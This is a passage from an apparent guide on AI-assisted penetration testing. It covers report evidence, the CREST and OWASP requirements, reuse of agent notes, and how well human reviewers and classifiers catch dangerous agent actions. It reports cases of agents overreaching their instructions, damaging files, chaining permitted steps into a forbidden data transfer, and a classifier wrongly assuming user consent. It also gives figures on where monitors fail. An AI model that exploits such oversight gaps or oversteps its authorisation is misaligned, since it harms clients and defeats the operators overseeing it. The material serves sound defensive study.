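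Human testers also miss a lot. The ten professionals found 49 different weaknesses, but the most successful found only 13, and most of the 49 were each found by only one or two people. No human exploited an old server that their browsers would not load because of its outdated encryption, but both versions of ARTEMIS did. Ten hours is short for a network of that size, and real tests usually last one to two weeks. Even so, when one tester reports "nothing found", another might well have found something.

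For the insurer's login, the reviewer could ask for the following evidence.

| Question | Evidence | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Did the tool test the right system? | Addresses and responses in the raw log | It tested a copy on a staging server |
| Which kinds of user did it try? | A successful login for each test account | It never tried a claims handler's account |
| Did it stay logged in? | A page that only that user can open, loaded at the start and the end | The session expired halfway through |
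| Did anything block it? | Error responses, and the insurer's firewall log | The firewall rejected most of the requests |
| Which kinds of weakness did it look for? | A list of completed, failed and skipped tests | It skipped password resets |
| Why did it stop? | The last entries in the log | It ran out of time |

If any of these answers is bad, the firm can repeat the missing part or narrow the claim. "We tested the login with two customer accounts on 3 and 4 June and found no weaknesses; we did not test staff accounts or password resets" is less comforting than "the login is secure", but the insurer can act on it. *Security Assessment Report Template* has fields for what the firm tested, what it excluded and why, the dates, and constraints such as "20 hours, black-box, no source access", meaning that the testers had 20 hours and no inside knowledge of the system.

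Vendors' standard reports can blur these limits. Ethiack offers a report for auditors, regulators and insurers that identifies which categories of weakness are "clean (attestation)". It also lists the tests performed and the assets excluded, which an auditor should read before accepting the word "clean". Cobalt publishes a table that claims "Full" coverage of broken access control, the category in which users can do things they shouldn't be allowed to do. That rating describes what the product can test in general, so it can't show that the tool tested every kind of user on a particular client's website.

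Fluid Attacks' *False negatives*, a vendor's policy page, counts a missed weakness as a false negative only if it was in scope and the firm had everything it needed to reproduce it. That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it excludes weaknesses behind a login if the client never supplied the password. A vendor could therefore report a low false-negative rate while large parts of a system went untested. A wrong "clear" verdict can also cause harm after the contract ends if next year's testers reuse it, as discussed in "Reviewing what is carried into later tests".

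### What CREST and OWASP require of reports

Two requirements in CREST's optional Annex B cover this stage. Under PT-AI.5, as Kucinic paraphrases it, AI can't determine findings on its own. Qualified testers remain responsible for validating weaknesses, judging whether attackers can exploit them, rating their severity and setting priorities. Under PT-AI.6, firms may use AI to speed up reporting and remediation advice, but an expert must review every deliverable before it reaches the client.

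Neither paraphrase requires the expert to be someone other than the operator, so a firm could comply without elevated review. PT-AI.5 also concerns findings, which don't include "nothing found" verdicts. PT-AI.6 covers those verdicts because they appear in the report, but an expert who reads only the report can't tell whether they are true. A client could ask whether the reviewer also sees the logs.

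OWASP's APTS has a separate group of 15 reporting requirements for autonomous platforms. The table lists the most relevant ones and the tier at which OWASP introduces each.

| Subject | Requirement | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Evidence for each finding (RP-001), a process for human review (RP-002) and a record of where each finding came from (RP-004) | 2 |
| Reproduction | Findings that others can reproduce independently (RP-007) | 3, recommended |
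| Confidence | A score for each finding, with a method that others can audit (RP-003) | 2 |
| Error rates | Disclosure of the false-positive rate (RP-006) | 1 |
| Error rates | Disclosure of the false-negative rate and how the platform measures it (RP-009) | 2 |
| Coverage | Disclosure of which weaknesses the platform tests for (RP-008) | 1 |
| Repair | Advice and priorities (RP-012) | 2 |

A Tier 1 platform therefore has to disclose how often its findings are false, but these reporting rules don't require a person to review them. OWASP describes Tier 2 as providing "independently verifiable findings", but it recommends independent reproducibility only at Tier 3 and doesn't require it at any tier. A buyer who wants someone to reproduce the findings should put that in the contract.

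The disclosed false-positive rate also needs a definition. In the example with 200 candidates, a vendor could truthfully give 10%, the share of false candidates that got through, or 37%, the share of reported findings that were false, which is the number the insurer will care about.

False-negative rates are harder to establish because nobody knows how many weaknesses a live system has. A vendor can measure its platform's rate on practice systems with known flaws, but the result may not hold on the insurer's network. OWASP recommends benchmarking detection at Tier 3 (RP-010) but does not require it, so a Tier 2 vendor may have little evidence for the figure that RP-009 requires. The client should ask which systems the vendor used and how closely they resemble its own.

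Confidence scores need a similar check. If a platform gives 100 findings a score of 90%, about 90 of them should turn out to be real. A firm can test this by recording each score next to the reviewer's verdict. Until it has done so for a reasonable number of findings, it shouldn't give high-scoring findings a lighter review.

In April 2026, APTS gained a template for recording human reviews of critical findings, according to hinotoi-agent's *Daily security note · Apr 23, 2026* (2026), a contributor's log. The template covers the reviewer's identity and qualifications, the evidence for approval, and notes. A firm could also use it for other findings and for "nothing found" verdicts.

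## Reviewing what is carried into later tests

A year after the first test, the insurer hires the same firm again. The new team inherits a map of the network, the agent's notes, last year's report and a folder of scripts. These save days of work, but any errors in them can shape the new test before it starts.

### What remains after a test

| Item | Possible error | Effect on the next test |
|---|---|---|
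| System map | It omits a server | Nobody tests that server |
| Agent's notes or memory | They record a guess as a fact | The agent skips an attack that would have worked |
| "Clear" verdict | The tool missed a weakness | Testers spend their time elsewhere |
| Baseline, the earlier results that testers compare new ones with | It includes a weakness as normal behaviour | The comparison shows no change, so nobody looks |
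| Retest result | It marks an open weakness "fixed" | Nobody tries the attack again |
| Shared script | It reports success whatever the server returns | Every client gets the same false finding |
| Shared prompt | It leaves out staff accounts | Every agent that uses it leaves them out too |

These errors are harder to spot once their origin is lost. Suppose the agent's login attempts on a claims server slow down, and it notes that the server "probably blocks repeated guesses". The summary at the end of the test drops "probably". The next year's agent reads that the server blocks guessing, skips that attack and repeats the statement in its own report. By the third year, two reports contain the claim, and a reviewer could reasonably take this as confirmation, although nobody has tested it.

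The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Pentest Assurance Standard (APAS)* (2026), which sets rules for judging whether clients can rely on autonomous tests, doesn't count agreement between two parts of an AI system within a single test as observing the target. The same reasoning applies when two reports agree because the second took its claim from the first.

Human testers' notes have always contained guesses, but the tester could often say which parts were guesses. A model can write hundreds of notes in a day, all in the same confident tone. Penligent, a vendor, warns in a blog post that a testing agent that confuses scope, credentials or the quality of its evidence can waste hours or create real risk.

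Better memory doesn't solve this. *Shell or Nothing* (2025) introduces TermiAgent, a testing agent designed to keep track of earlier information as the record of a test grows. In trials on a benchmark of 510 practice machines, it outperformed earlier agents at gaining control of its targets. But if some of an agent's notes are wrong, recalling them more reliably makes it more likely to act on them.

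### A gate for reuse

Published guidance on agent memory is still fairly general. AWS gives its lowest maturity level to memory that agents share without partitions and write to without validation, because invented statements then spread unchecked. NHIMG finds no universal standard but suggests human review of memory updates that can influence actions outside the system. OWASP's APTS recommends governing persistent memory (TP-020) from Tier 2 but doesn't require it. The gate described here draws on this guidance, but its steps are based mostly on the failures in the table above rather than on an established procedure.

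An item should enter the shared library only with a record of where it came from. For part of the insurer's login verdict, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | One customer can't open another customer's claims |
| Source | Agent run of 3 and 4 June, with the operator's name |
| Versions | The model, the prompt and the website release |
| Evidence | A link to the raw requests and responses |
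| Observed | The server refused every attempt between two test customers |
| Inferred by the model | Staff accounts follow the same rules |
| Expires | 4 December, or earlier if the model or website changes |
| Admitted by | A tester who didn't create the item |

The "Observed" and "Inferred by the model" rows matter most. The next team can rely on the observed refusals while the record is valid, but it should treat the inference about staff accounts as a suggestion for what to test. If the record combined the two rows into "access controls work", the team would have no reason to log in as a claims handler.

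The person who approves an item for later tests should open the evidence and check that it supports the claim, because the item's creator already believes it. Once approved, the item should not be changed without another review. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of its AI security guidance, recommends protecting the integrity of plan libraries and templates in agent systems. Prompts need this protection as much as scripts do, because deleting one sentence from a prompt can change what every later agent tests.

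The right expiry date depends on how quickly the facts change. A map of cloud servers can be out of date within days, while a note that a certain model of printer crashes under heavy scanning may hold until the manufacturer updates its software. The record should also expire no later than the date when the evidence behind it is deleted. If the firm deletes the raw logs after six months, as its contract may require, nobody can check the claim after that.

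No firm could review every note an agent writes. A simpler rule is to keep notes inside the engagement and, when it ends, delete all but the few that someone has a reason to reuse in later tests. The firm will lose some useful details and spend time finding them again, but a client who wants an independent look each year is partly paying for that repetition.

### How wrong clearances add up

The gate won't catch every wrong verdict, so the firm also needs to recheck a random share of the items it has already admitted.

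Suppose the firm clears 40 new functions of the insurer's website each quarter, where a function is something a user can do, such as uploading a photo of a damaged car. If 5% of those clearances are wrong, two wrong ones join the list each quarter, and without rechecks there are eight after four quarters.

Now suppose that each quarter, before adding the new verdicts, the firm rechecks a random quarter of the standing ones. If the rechecks catch every error, the expected number of wrong clearances is:

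this quarter = 0.75 × last quarter + 2

This gives about 5.5 after four quarters. The calculation assumes that the error rate stays at 5% and that the website's existing functions don't change. The last column below assumes that rechecks catch only half of the errors they encounter.

| After | No rechecks | Rechecks catch every error | Rechecks catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 2 | 2 | 2 |
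| 2 quarters | 4 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 3 quarters | 6 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| 4 quarters | 8 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| 8 quarters | 16 | 7.2 | 10.5 |

In the first year, the firm does about 60 rechecks and removes two or three wrong clearances, which is a modest benefit. The benefit grows over time, because the number of wrong clearances levels off at eight with perfect rechecks but keeps growing without them.

The last column is probably more realistic, because an agent that repeats a test with the same prompt and accounts may well miss the same weakness again. A recheck should therefore change something that could have caused the miss, such as the tester, the tool or the type of account.

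A round of rechecks that finds no errors is weak evidence that the list is sound. In the second quarter, the firm rechecks ten of 40 clearances, and there is a 56% chance that it picks neither of the two wrong ones. It might do better to concentrate on functions that pay out money, where a missed weakness costs most. But it still needs a random sample as well, because rechecking only those functions can't show how often the verdicts are wrong across the whole site.

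### Changes that cancel a clearance

A clearance records that a particular model found nothing in a particular version of a system. If either changes, the firm should cancel the clearance by listing the function as untested until someone checks it again.

A clearance from an earlier test may no longer hold after the client's system changes. An insurer, for example, might add accounts for brokers or move its login to an outside provider. It might also restore an old backup, which can bring back a weakness it repaired months ago. Two pages can share code, so a new release of one can affect the other. If the insurer can't say what a release changed, the testing firm should cancel every clearance for that application.

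There is a less obvious case for cancelling a clearance after a change of model, even if the insurer's website has not changed, because "nothing found" partly depends on the ability of the model that looked. Scores on CVE-Bench have risen so fast that a year-old clearance may be a poor guide to what an attacker with a newer model could find. A new model may also refuse a task that the old one performed, so part of a test run from a shared prompt can be skipped without anyone noticing.

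Direct observations remain valid when the model changes. If last year's log shows one customer opening another's claim, the server allowed it, whichever model sent the request. Only the inferences and the "nothing found" verdicts need to be reviewed again.

Some vendors update their models every few months, and a firm that cancelled all its clearances after each update might never have a valid one. The firm could keep the same model version throughout an engagement, then retest the most sensitive functions first after an update. It could also keep older clearances until they expire if the new model, run on a set of practice systems, finds nothing the old one missed.

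All of this depends on knowing that the model has changed. OWASP requires platforms to pin model versions (TP-002), track model changes (AR-019) and notify customers of updates that affect behaviour (AR-018), but only from Tier 2 up. A client whose vendor claims Tier 1 should ask for the model version in every report.

Continuous testing makes old and new results particularly easy to mix up. APTS requires vendors to define the boundaries of each engagement in recurring tests (SE-017), also from Tier 2. The Cloud Security Alliance leaves always-on operation out of the first version of APAS and requires any claim about such a service to refer to one bounded engagement. "Continuously tested" should therefore come with a list of dated runs. The APAS rules are useful as contract language, although APAS is very new, its four credited contributors all work for Terra Security, and nobody can certify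 a tool under it until the companion documents appear.

### Repeating the original demonstration

Suppose last year's report showed that an insurer's customers could read each other's claims by changing a number in a web address. The insurer's developers write that the website "now checks who owns each claim". An agent that reads this message, or even the new code, might wrongly conclude that the weakness is gone, because the developers may have fixed only the test copy of the website, or the new check may not have reached every server.

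The retest therefore has to repeat the original demonstration against the live website, as APAS requires. The tester runs the recorded steps for that finding and reports whether the weakness is still present, partly resolved or no longer reproducible. "No longer reproducible" is more careful than "fixed" because the tester may not know whether the weakness has been repaired. Letting an agent explore the website again isn't a substitute, because it may miss the weakness by looking elsewhere. APAS doesn't accept a failure to find the weakness again as proof of a repair.

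The demonstration can also fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. If the test account's password has expired, the server will refuse every request, even legitimate ones. The tester should first use the account to open its own claim, which should work, and then try the other customer's. If the server refuses the second request, the tester should try other routes to the same data, in case the patch is too narrow. As with any attack code, the tester should also recheck the old script's target and effects before running it.

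Some weaknesses appear only occasionally, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that a repair worked. APAS compares the success rate after the repair with the rate before it. If the demonstration used to work three times in ten, five failures in a row would still happen about 17% of the time without any repair. The tester would need nine failures in a row to bring that probability below 5%. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent.

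Other demonstrations, such as the duplicated payment, are too dangerous to repeat. For these, APAS lets the tester examine the repair and the system's current state instead, as long as the tester discloses this in the report and doesn't claim to have reproduced the original weakness.

### Keeping one client's data out of another's test

So far, the old material has gone back to the insurer. Reusing it for a different client can also reveal the insurer's secrets.

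A script may contain a password that an operator typed in to save time. A prompt may include a page from the insurer's report as an example of good writing. An agent that uses one memory for all its work may search for "claims server" during a test of a rival insurer and retrieve the first insurer's network layout. It could then send those details to an outside model or copy them into the rival's report. A script can also contain the old target's address. If someone runs it for the next client without changing the address, it will attack the first insurer, whose permission for testing has ended.

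PT-AI.3 in CREST's optional Annex B covers the protection of test data. Kucinic paraphrases it as requiring firms to show appropriate controls over client data in AI workflows, including its confidentiality, storage, processing and jurisdiction. Kucinic doesn't mention reuse, but confidentiality must at least mean that the rival doesn't see the insurer's data. On jurisdiction, Packetlabs promises that client information stays in the approved region during AI processing. A firm with offices in several countries that made this promise would have to apply it to its shared library too.

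Firms that haven't adopted the annex still have duties under Domain 7. According to Kucinic, CREST counts AI use as "material" even when a model only summarises client information, and firms need documented controls for it. An agent that turns the insurer's logs into notes for later tests seems to qualify.

APTS requires autonomous platforms to maintain isolation between customers and between engagements (TP-017), but only from Tier 2. The duty to notify customers of breaches (TP-018) applies from Tier 1, so a Tier 1 vendor might have to tell the insurer about a leak without ever having had to meet the isolation requirement. Testing the isolation by attacking it (MR-021) is mandatory only at Tier 3. A client that shares a platform with its competitors should ask for both the isolation and the testing, whatever tier the vendor claims.

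The safest arrangement is separate storage for each client, with its own access rights and search index. Telling the agent to ignore other clients' notes is much weaker, because the agent has to read them to know what to ignore. Credentials shouldn't be in the notes. OWASP recommends storing them in a secret manager, a program that controls access to passwords and keys, and checking tools and plugins for credentials that programmers have left in the code.

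NHIMG recommends redacting or summarising conversations that may contain secrets before storing them. This conflicts with the need to keep evidence, because a summary can't prove what the server returned. The firm can keep the raw evidence in the insurer's archive and put only a link to it in the note. A team working for another client can't open that link.

Removing the client's name is rarely enough to anonymize material for the shared library. A description such as "a regional insurer with an unpatched payment server" may identify the company to anyone in the industry. The person who approves a script for the library should replace every address, account name and password with a blank that the next operator must fill in, then run the script on a practice system to check that it still works. The firm can reuse what it learned about a product, such as the scan rate at which a certain printer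 crashes, but the record of which of the insurer's offices has that printer should stay in the insurer's archive.

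## What an operator's judgement can and cannot catch

Every check described so far, from the review of attack code to the gate on the shared library, depends on a person noticing errors. Experts notice some errors easily, but others look exactly like correct work, and a reviewer can miss them even after several careful readings.

### Errors that survive careful reading

An experienced tester will reject many of a model's mistakes at a glance. If the model suggests using a Windows attack tool on one of the insurer's Linux servers, the tester will recognize the mistake from the tool's name. A finding that cites a software version the manufacturer never released must be wrong, and a command aimed at a rival insurer's website is plainly out of scope. Unlike the errors in this table, these all contradict something the tester already knows.

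| Type of error | What the reviewer reads | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Untested claim | "The password-reset page blocks repeated attempts" | A log with no repeated attempts in it |
| Omission | Results for eleven pages, all in order | A list of the site's pages, which has twelve |
| Unfamiliar technology | A confident account of how the insurer's mainframe controls access | Someone who administers that mainframe |
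| Error in the summary | "Test host with no live data" | The host's actual database connection |

A reviewer can reason correctly from a wrong summary and still reach the wrong answer. For example, a reviewer who is wrongly told that a host has no live data might approve a heavy scan of it, which would be sensible if the information were true.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a paper on AI in security operations, cites a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. In that study, summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong. When analysts wrote the summaries themselves, a model's help could save them effort and make the summaries easier to read.

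A short request can hide just as much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it lets the script run whatever code it contains.

Sometimes every part of a request is acceptable and the problem is an earlier action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the tool is permitted and the file name is ordinary. A reviewer on the insurer's test would face the same problem if an agent copied medical claims into its notes, then asked to upload the notes to an approved server.

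### Automation bias in older research

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A reviewer makes an error of commission by passing a false finding, and an error of omission by accepting that the insurer's login is secure because the tool raised no alarm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that researchers found both kinds of error in aviation and monitoring tasks long before language models.

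Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which the European Data Protection Supervisor quotes in its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A company automates a job because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine does it properly. The operator can't follow the machine's work in real time, and so can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. An operator watching an AI agent send hundreds of requests a minute is in much the same position.

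People also find it hard to keep watching when nothing happens. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. A tester watching a log for the third night in a row risks the same lapse.

Expertise doesn't seem to remove automation bias. In a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. EDPS doesn't report how large either effect was. The second result particularly matters in security testing because a language model can write a neat explanation for a wrong answer.

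Reviewers also respond to what their employer wants. EDPS describes field experiments on recruitment and lending in which 1,400 professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones. A testing firm that rewards operators for finishing early should expect them to approve more AI-generated work.

### What people do with permission requests

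Coding agents provide the best recent figures because they ask for permission often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97. Users reject plans more often than single commands, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But they may also reject a plan because it is clumsy, which is rarely a reason to refuse a command.

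A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, users had set the agent to approve everything, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect, so some reports probably involved both. People switch off the prompts because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session. This is approval fatigue, in which repeated requests wear down the attention that each one gets.

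Anthropic also ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier, a model that decides whether to block each command, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

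Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default. The testers also worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they had little to lose. A penetration tester whose client could lose its payment server should do better than 13.6%. The decline during sessions is more worrying, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

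Hossain and colleagues studied what reviewers need to see. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
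| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of organising those facts around the combined effect is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two screens.

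Even with the most basic screen, volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, about three times the rate in Anthropic's study. This may be because half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers soon learned to expect them. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones, which is closer to an operator's normal work.

### Where the evidence may not transfer

None of these experiments tested penetration testers checking attack code or findings. Testers' job is to distrust systems, and that habit may protect them, but it may fail when the system is their own tool. The closest evidence is a 2023 study, cited in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026), in which developers with AI assistants introduced more security bugs and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

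Research on security staff mostly covers what they say about AI tools and how they use them. The 25 practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) named over-reliance on language models as a central concern. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a ten-month study in which 45 analysts used GPT-4 mainly to interpret commands, scripts and system data, not to make decisions. That is more reassuring, but an analyst who keeps the final decision can still base it on a wrong interpretation.

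Older experiments on over-reliance usually used tasks with a right answer, such as whether a mammogram showed a tumour. A model's report can be partly right or a matter of opinion, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives this as a reason the older measures fit language models poorly. Two good testers may disagree about whether a weakness is "medium" or "high", so a reviewer who accepts the model's "medium" hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

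According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of the bias also seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A reviewer who signs a report that an insurer will read may therefore take more care than an anonymous volunteer. The figures from coding studies are better evidence that the problem exists than of how often it will occur in a testing firm.

*AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 33 deliberately vulnerable systems. An agent working alone completed 21% of the tasks, while one with human help completed 64%. On the 11 tasks based on publicly known weaknesses, human help raised the number completed from one to eight. These figures are not evidence about human review, because they measure whether the task was finished, not whether the person noticed the agent's mistakes. A person can give an agent an excellent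 hint and then approve a harmful command. Agents have also improved enormously since 2024, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

### Ninety-six seconds for each request

Suppose an agent testing the insurer's systems sends 300 approval requests in an eight-hour day. One reviewer working without breaks has 96 seconds for each. If only 30 need elevated review, the reviewer can spend 12 minutes on each of those and still have two hours left.

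In 96 seconds, a reviewer can read a short command and check its target against the scope. In 12 minutes, the reviewer can also look up who owns the target, open the log and read a fairly short script. Neither is enough time for the six-step review of new attack code.

Reviewers can approve unsafe requests even when they have enough time. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 38.6 seconds with the full log, well under the 96 seconds available, and still approved about a third of the unsafe requests. Attention may also fall over the day. At one request every 96 seconds, a reviewer reaches the fiftieth after 80 minutes. If attention falls as it did in Anthropic's study, the reviewer will spend most of the day past the point where the testers in that study caught only one dangerous command in 20.

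The reviewer needs the two remaining hours because requests arrive in bunches, some require a call to the client, and he has to eat. If the firm had him use that time to glance at the other 270 requests, he would have about 27 seconds for each and would be tired again by the time an important one arrived. Leaving those requests out of his review saves work only if the operator's routine check or a software limit can handle them safely.

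### When the second reviewer copies the first

A second reviewer helps most when the two people make different mistakes. Suppose that each misses 20% of dangerous requests. If they judge independently, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the second simply copies the first half the time, they jointly miss 12%, three times as many. The general formula is:

joint miss rate = m × [c + (1 − c) × m]

Here m is each reviewer's miss rate and c is the share of cases in which the second reviewer copies the first. With m at 20% and c at 50%, the combined miss rate is 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.1), or 12%. If the second reviewer always copies the first, the combined rate stays at 20%, and the second review adds cost and another sign-off without catching any more errors.

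A reviewer can copy a colleague's judgement without meaning to. One who sees "approved by Sarah" at the top of the screen may read the rest more quickly, particularly if Sarah is senior. Two reviewers who have had no contact can also miss the same error because they took the same courses or received the same misleading summary.

Anthropic's study makes it possible to check whether a person and a classifier miss the same commands. The classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of those 116, but would have refused about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's. They refused a larger share of the commands that the classifier blocked, 137 of 937. This suggests that some commands were hard for both to catch, though six is a small number. Adding the testers' review after the classifier would have raised the total caught from 937 to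 943.

A model in the second role may also defer to the first verdict it reads. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether models that audit code rely too much on assurances from static-analysis tools, which check code without running it.

### How the wording of a request shapes the answer

Suppose the agent proposes logging in to the insurer's second server with a claims handler's password. One platform shows the prompt "Continue validating access?" with a large "Continue" button and a small "Abort engagement" link, so the operator can refuse the login only by ending the whole test. Another platform names the server and the password's owner, and offers "Log in", "Don't log in" and "Ask the client" in the same type.

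*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that tools distinguish between refusing one action and rejecting the agent's whole approach. The second design is closer to this recommendation.

APTS now has an advisory practice, HO-A02, on AI influence over operators' decisions. jorgeraad, a software engineer at Pensar, which develops an open-source attack agent, proposed it in *Disclosure and Mitigation of AI Influence on Operator Decisions* (2026). He points out that APTS already requires approval gates and a record of who approved what, but doesn't address how the platform presents the choice. A log can therefore record that the operator approved an action without showing that the screen offered only one prominent option. He draws on research showing that people favour preselected answers and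 options listed early, even when nobody intends to manipulate them.

HO-A02 has four parts, in order of how cheap they are to implement:

1. Record whether the operator actively chose an answer or clicked through the default.
2. Log the model and prompt that shaped what the operator saw.
3. Record every option the system considered, including any that it removed before showing the screen.
4. At high-impact gates, preselect nothing and make refusal as prominent as approval. Consider randomising the order of the options, and requiring typed confirmation for the most severe actions.

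The APTS lead, Jinson Varghese, accepted the proposal on 1 May 2026 and marked it as a candidate requirement for version 0.2.0. For now it remains advisory. OWASP doesn't count advisory practices toward any tier, so a vendor can claim full conformance without following HO-A02.

The first three parts help an auditor find out after an incident that a screen was misleading. Only the fourth can change the operator's decision. But an operator who has learned where "refuse" appears may click the wrong button when the order changes, and typing "CONFIRM" forty times a night soon becomes a habit. The proposal includes no tests on penetration testers. A platform can remove some of the model's influence more directly by filling in the tool, target and account from its own records instead of letting the model describe them, as Hossain and colleagues do in their interface.

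### Ways to help reviewers, and their limits

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. This suits severity ratings. The reviewer reads the evidence about the insurer's storage server, writes "high", and only then sees that the model's rating is "medium", so someone has to explain the difference. The method does little to catch omissions, because the reviewer still judges from evidence that the tool selected. A reviewer in a hurry may also enter a guess just to reveal the model's answer.

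Putting raw evidence beside the summary lets the reviewer check a claim without searching for its source, but it also makes the work harder. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the average score on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 27.3 with the short description to 44.3 with the full log. They also cite an earlier study in which an interface helped people find errors faster but increased their false confidence. The reviewer should therefore see the evidence needed to test the claim, such as the server's response to a deliberately wrong password, rather than everything the agent recorded.

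Companies disagree about whether that evidence should include the agent's reasoning. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends giving reviewers the reasoning along with the data sources and possible consequences. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before its classifier sees a request, so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. Human reviewers can be persuaded too, so a reasonable compromise is to show them the reasoning only after they have looked at the other evidence and formed a view.

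A model cannot easily help people check its own answers. In one of two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people used online research to judge a model's long answers, and some also received the model's guidance on how to research its claims. The paper concludes that giving judges meaningful help is "non-trivial" when they know a system is usually, but not always, right.

Sending reviewers fewer requests preserves their attention for the important ones. AWS warns that requiring a person to approve every action leads to rubber-stamping. It recommends sorting requests with fixed rules instead of a model, because a model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent could be manipulated into classifying a dangerous request as low-risk. However, one wrong rule can exempt a whole class of actions from review. Turning past approvals into new rules is also risky, because repeated approvals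 may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference, as Salerno and colleagues caution.

A second reviewer who hasn't spent the afternoon answering prompts should look at the evidence before seeing the first reviewer's verdict. This makes copying the verdict less likely, but it can't supply knowledge that neither person has. If the insurer's claims run on a mainframe that no tester at the firm has used, an hour with its administrator will help more than a third tester's approval. Small firms may have nobody who is both qualified and fresh. Each firm will need to measure how much its reviewers miss, which is the subject of "Testing the gates and showing that they work".

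### Should a person approve every consequential step?

Supporters of step-by-step approval argue that nobody can foresee every situation. A person who sees each important action may notice that the agent has misunderstood the task, even if no rule forbids what it is doing. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) provides some evidence for this. In the study, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Plain-language rules written by people without professional software backgrounds blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review it.

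The best reply is that, in the same experiment, people explicitly approved most of the overreach when the agent asked. About six in seven testers in Anthropic's study also let the dangerous command through. When someone approves an action without thinking about it, the log still records a human decision, which gives the client false confidence.

The alternative is to let software enforce limits and reserve human review for selected decisions. Software isn't subject to fatigue, and Anthropic's classifier blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long the session lasted. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that tracks where data came from. When it could block actions, the share of attempts in which one agent caused an unsafe effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

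On 52 real examples of an agent exceeding its instructions, Anthropic's classifier missed 17%. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. This weakness matters more in a penetration test than in ordinary programming, because the client has authorised attacks. A classifier that blocks everything dangerous would stop the test, and one instructed to allow attacks may let through actions the client never approved. Simple limits, such as a network rule that allows only listed addresses, avoid this problem because they don't depend on interpreting anyone's intentions. But they can't identify a login to a permitted server that will lock out one of the client's employees.

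Even Anthropic, which sells the automated alternative, recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. For the insurer's test, the best arrangement is probably for software to enforce the targets and request rates while a person approves every use of captured credentials and every change to a live server. With 30 such actions a day, the two sides would want nearly the same thing. With 300, the firm should slow the agent down or bring in more reviewers, because the actions would be just as dangerous if it relabelled 270 of them as routine.

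## Testing the gates and showing that they work

To learn how much its reviewers miss, a firm has to give them work with known errors. It can't learn this from the approval log, because an approval that missed an error looks the same there as a correct one.

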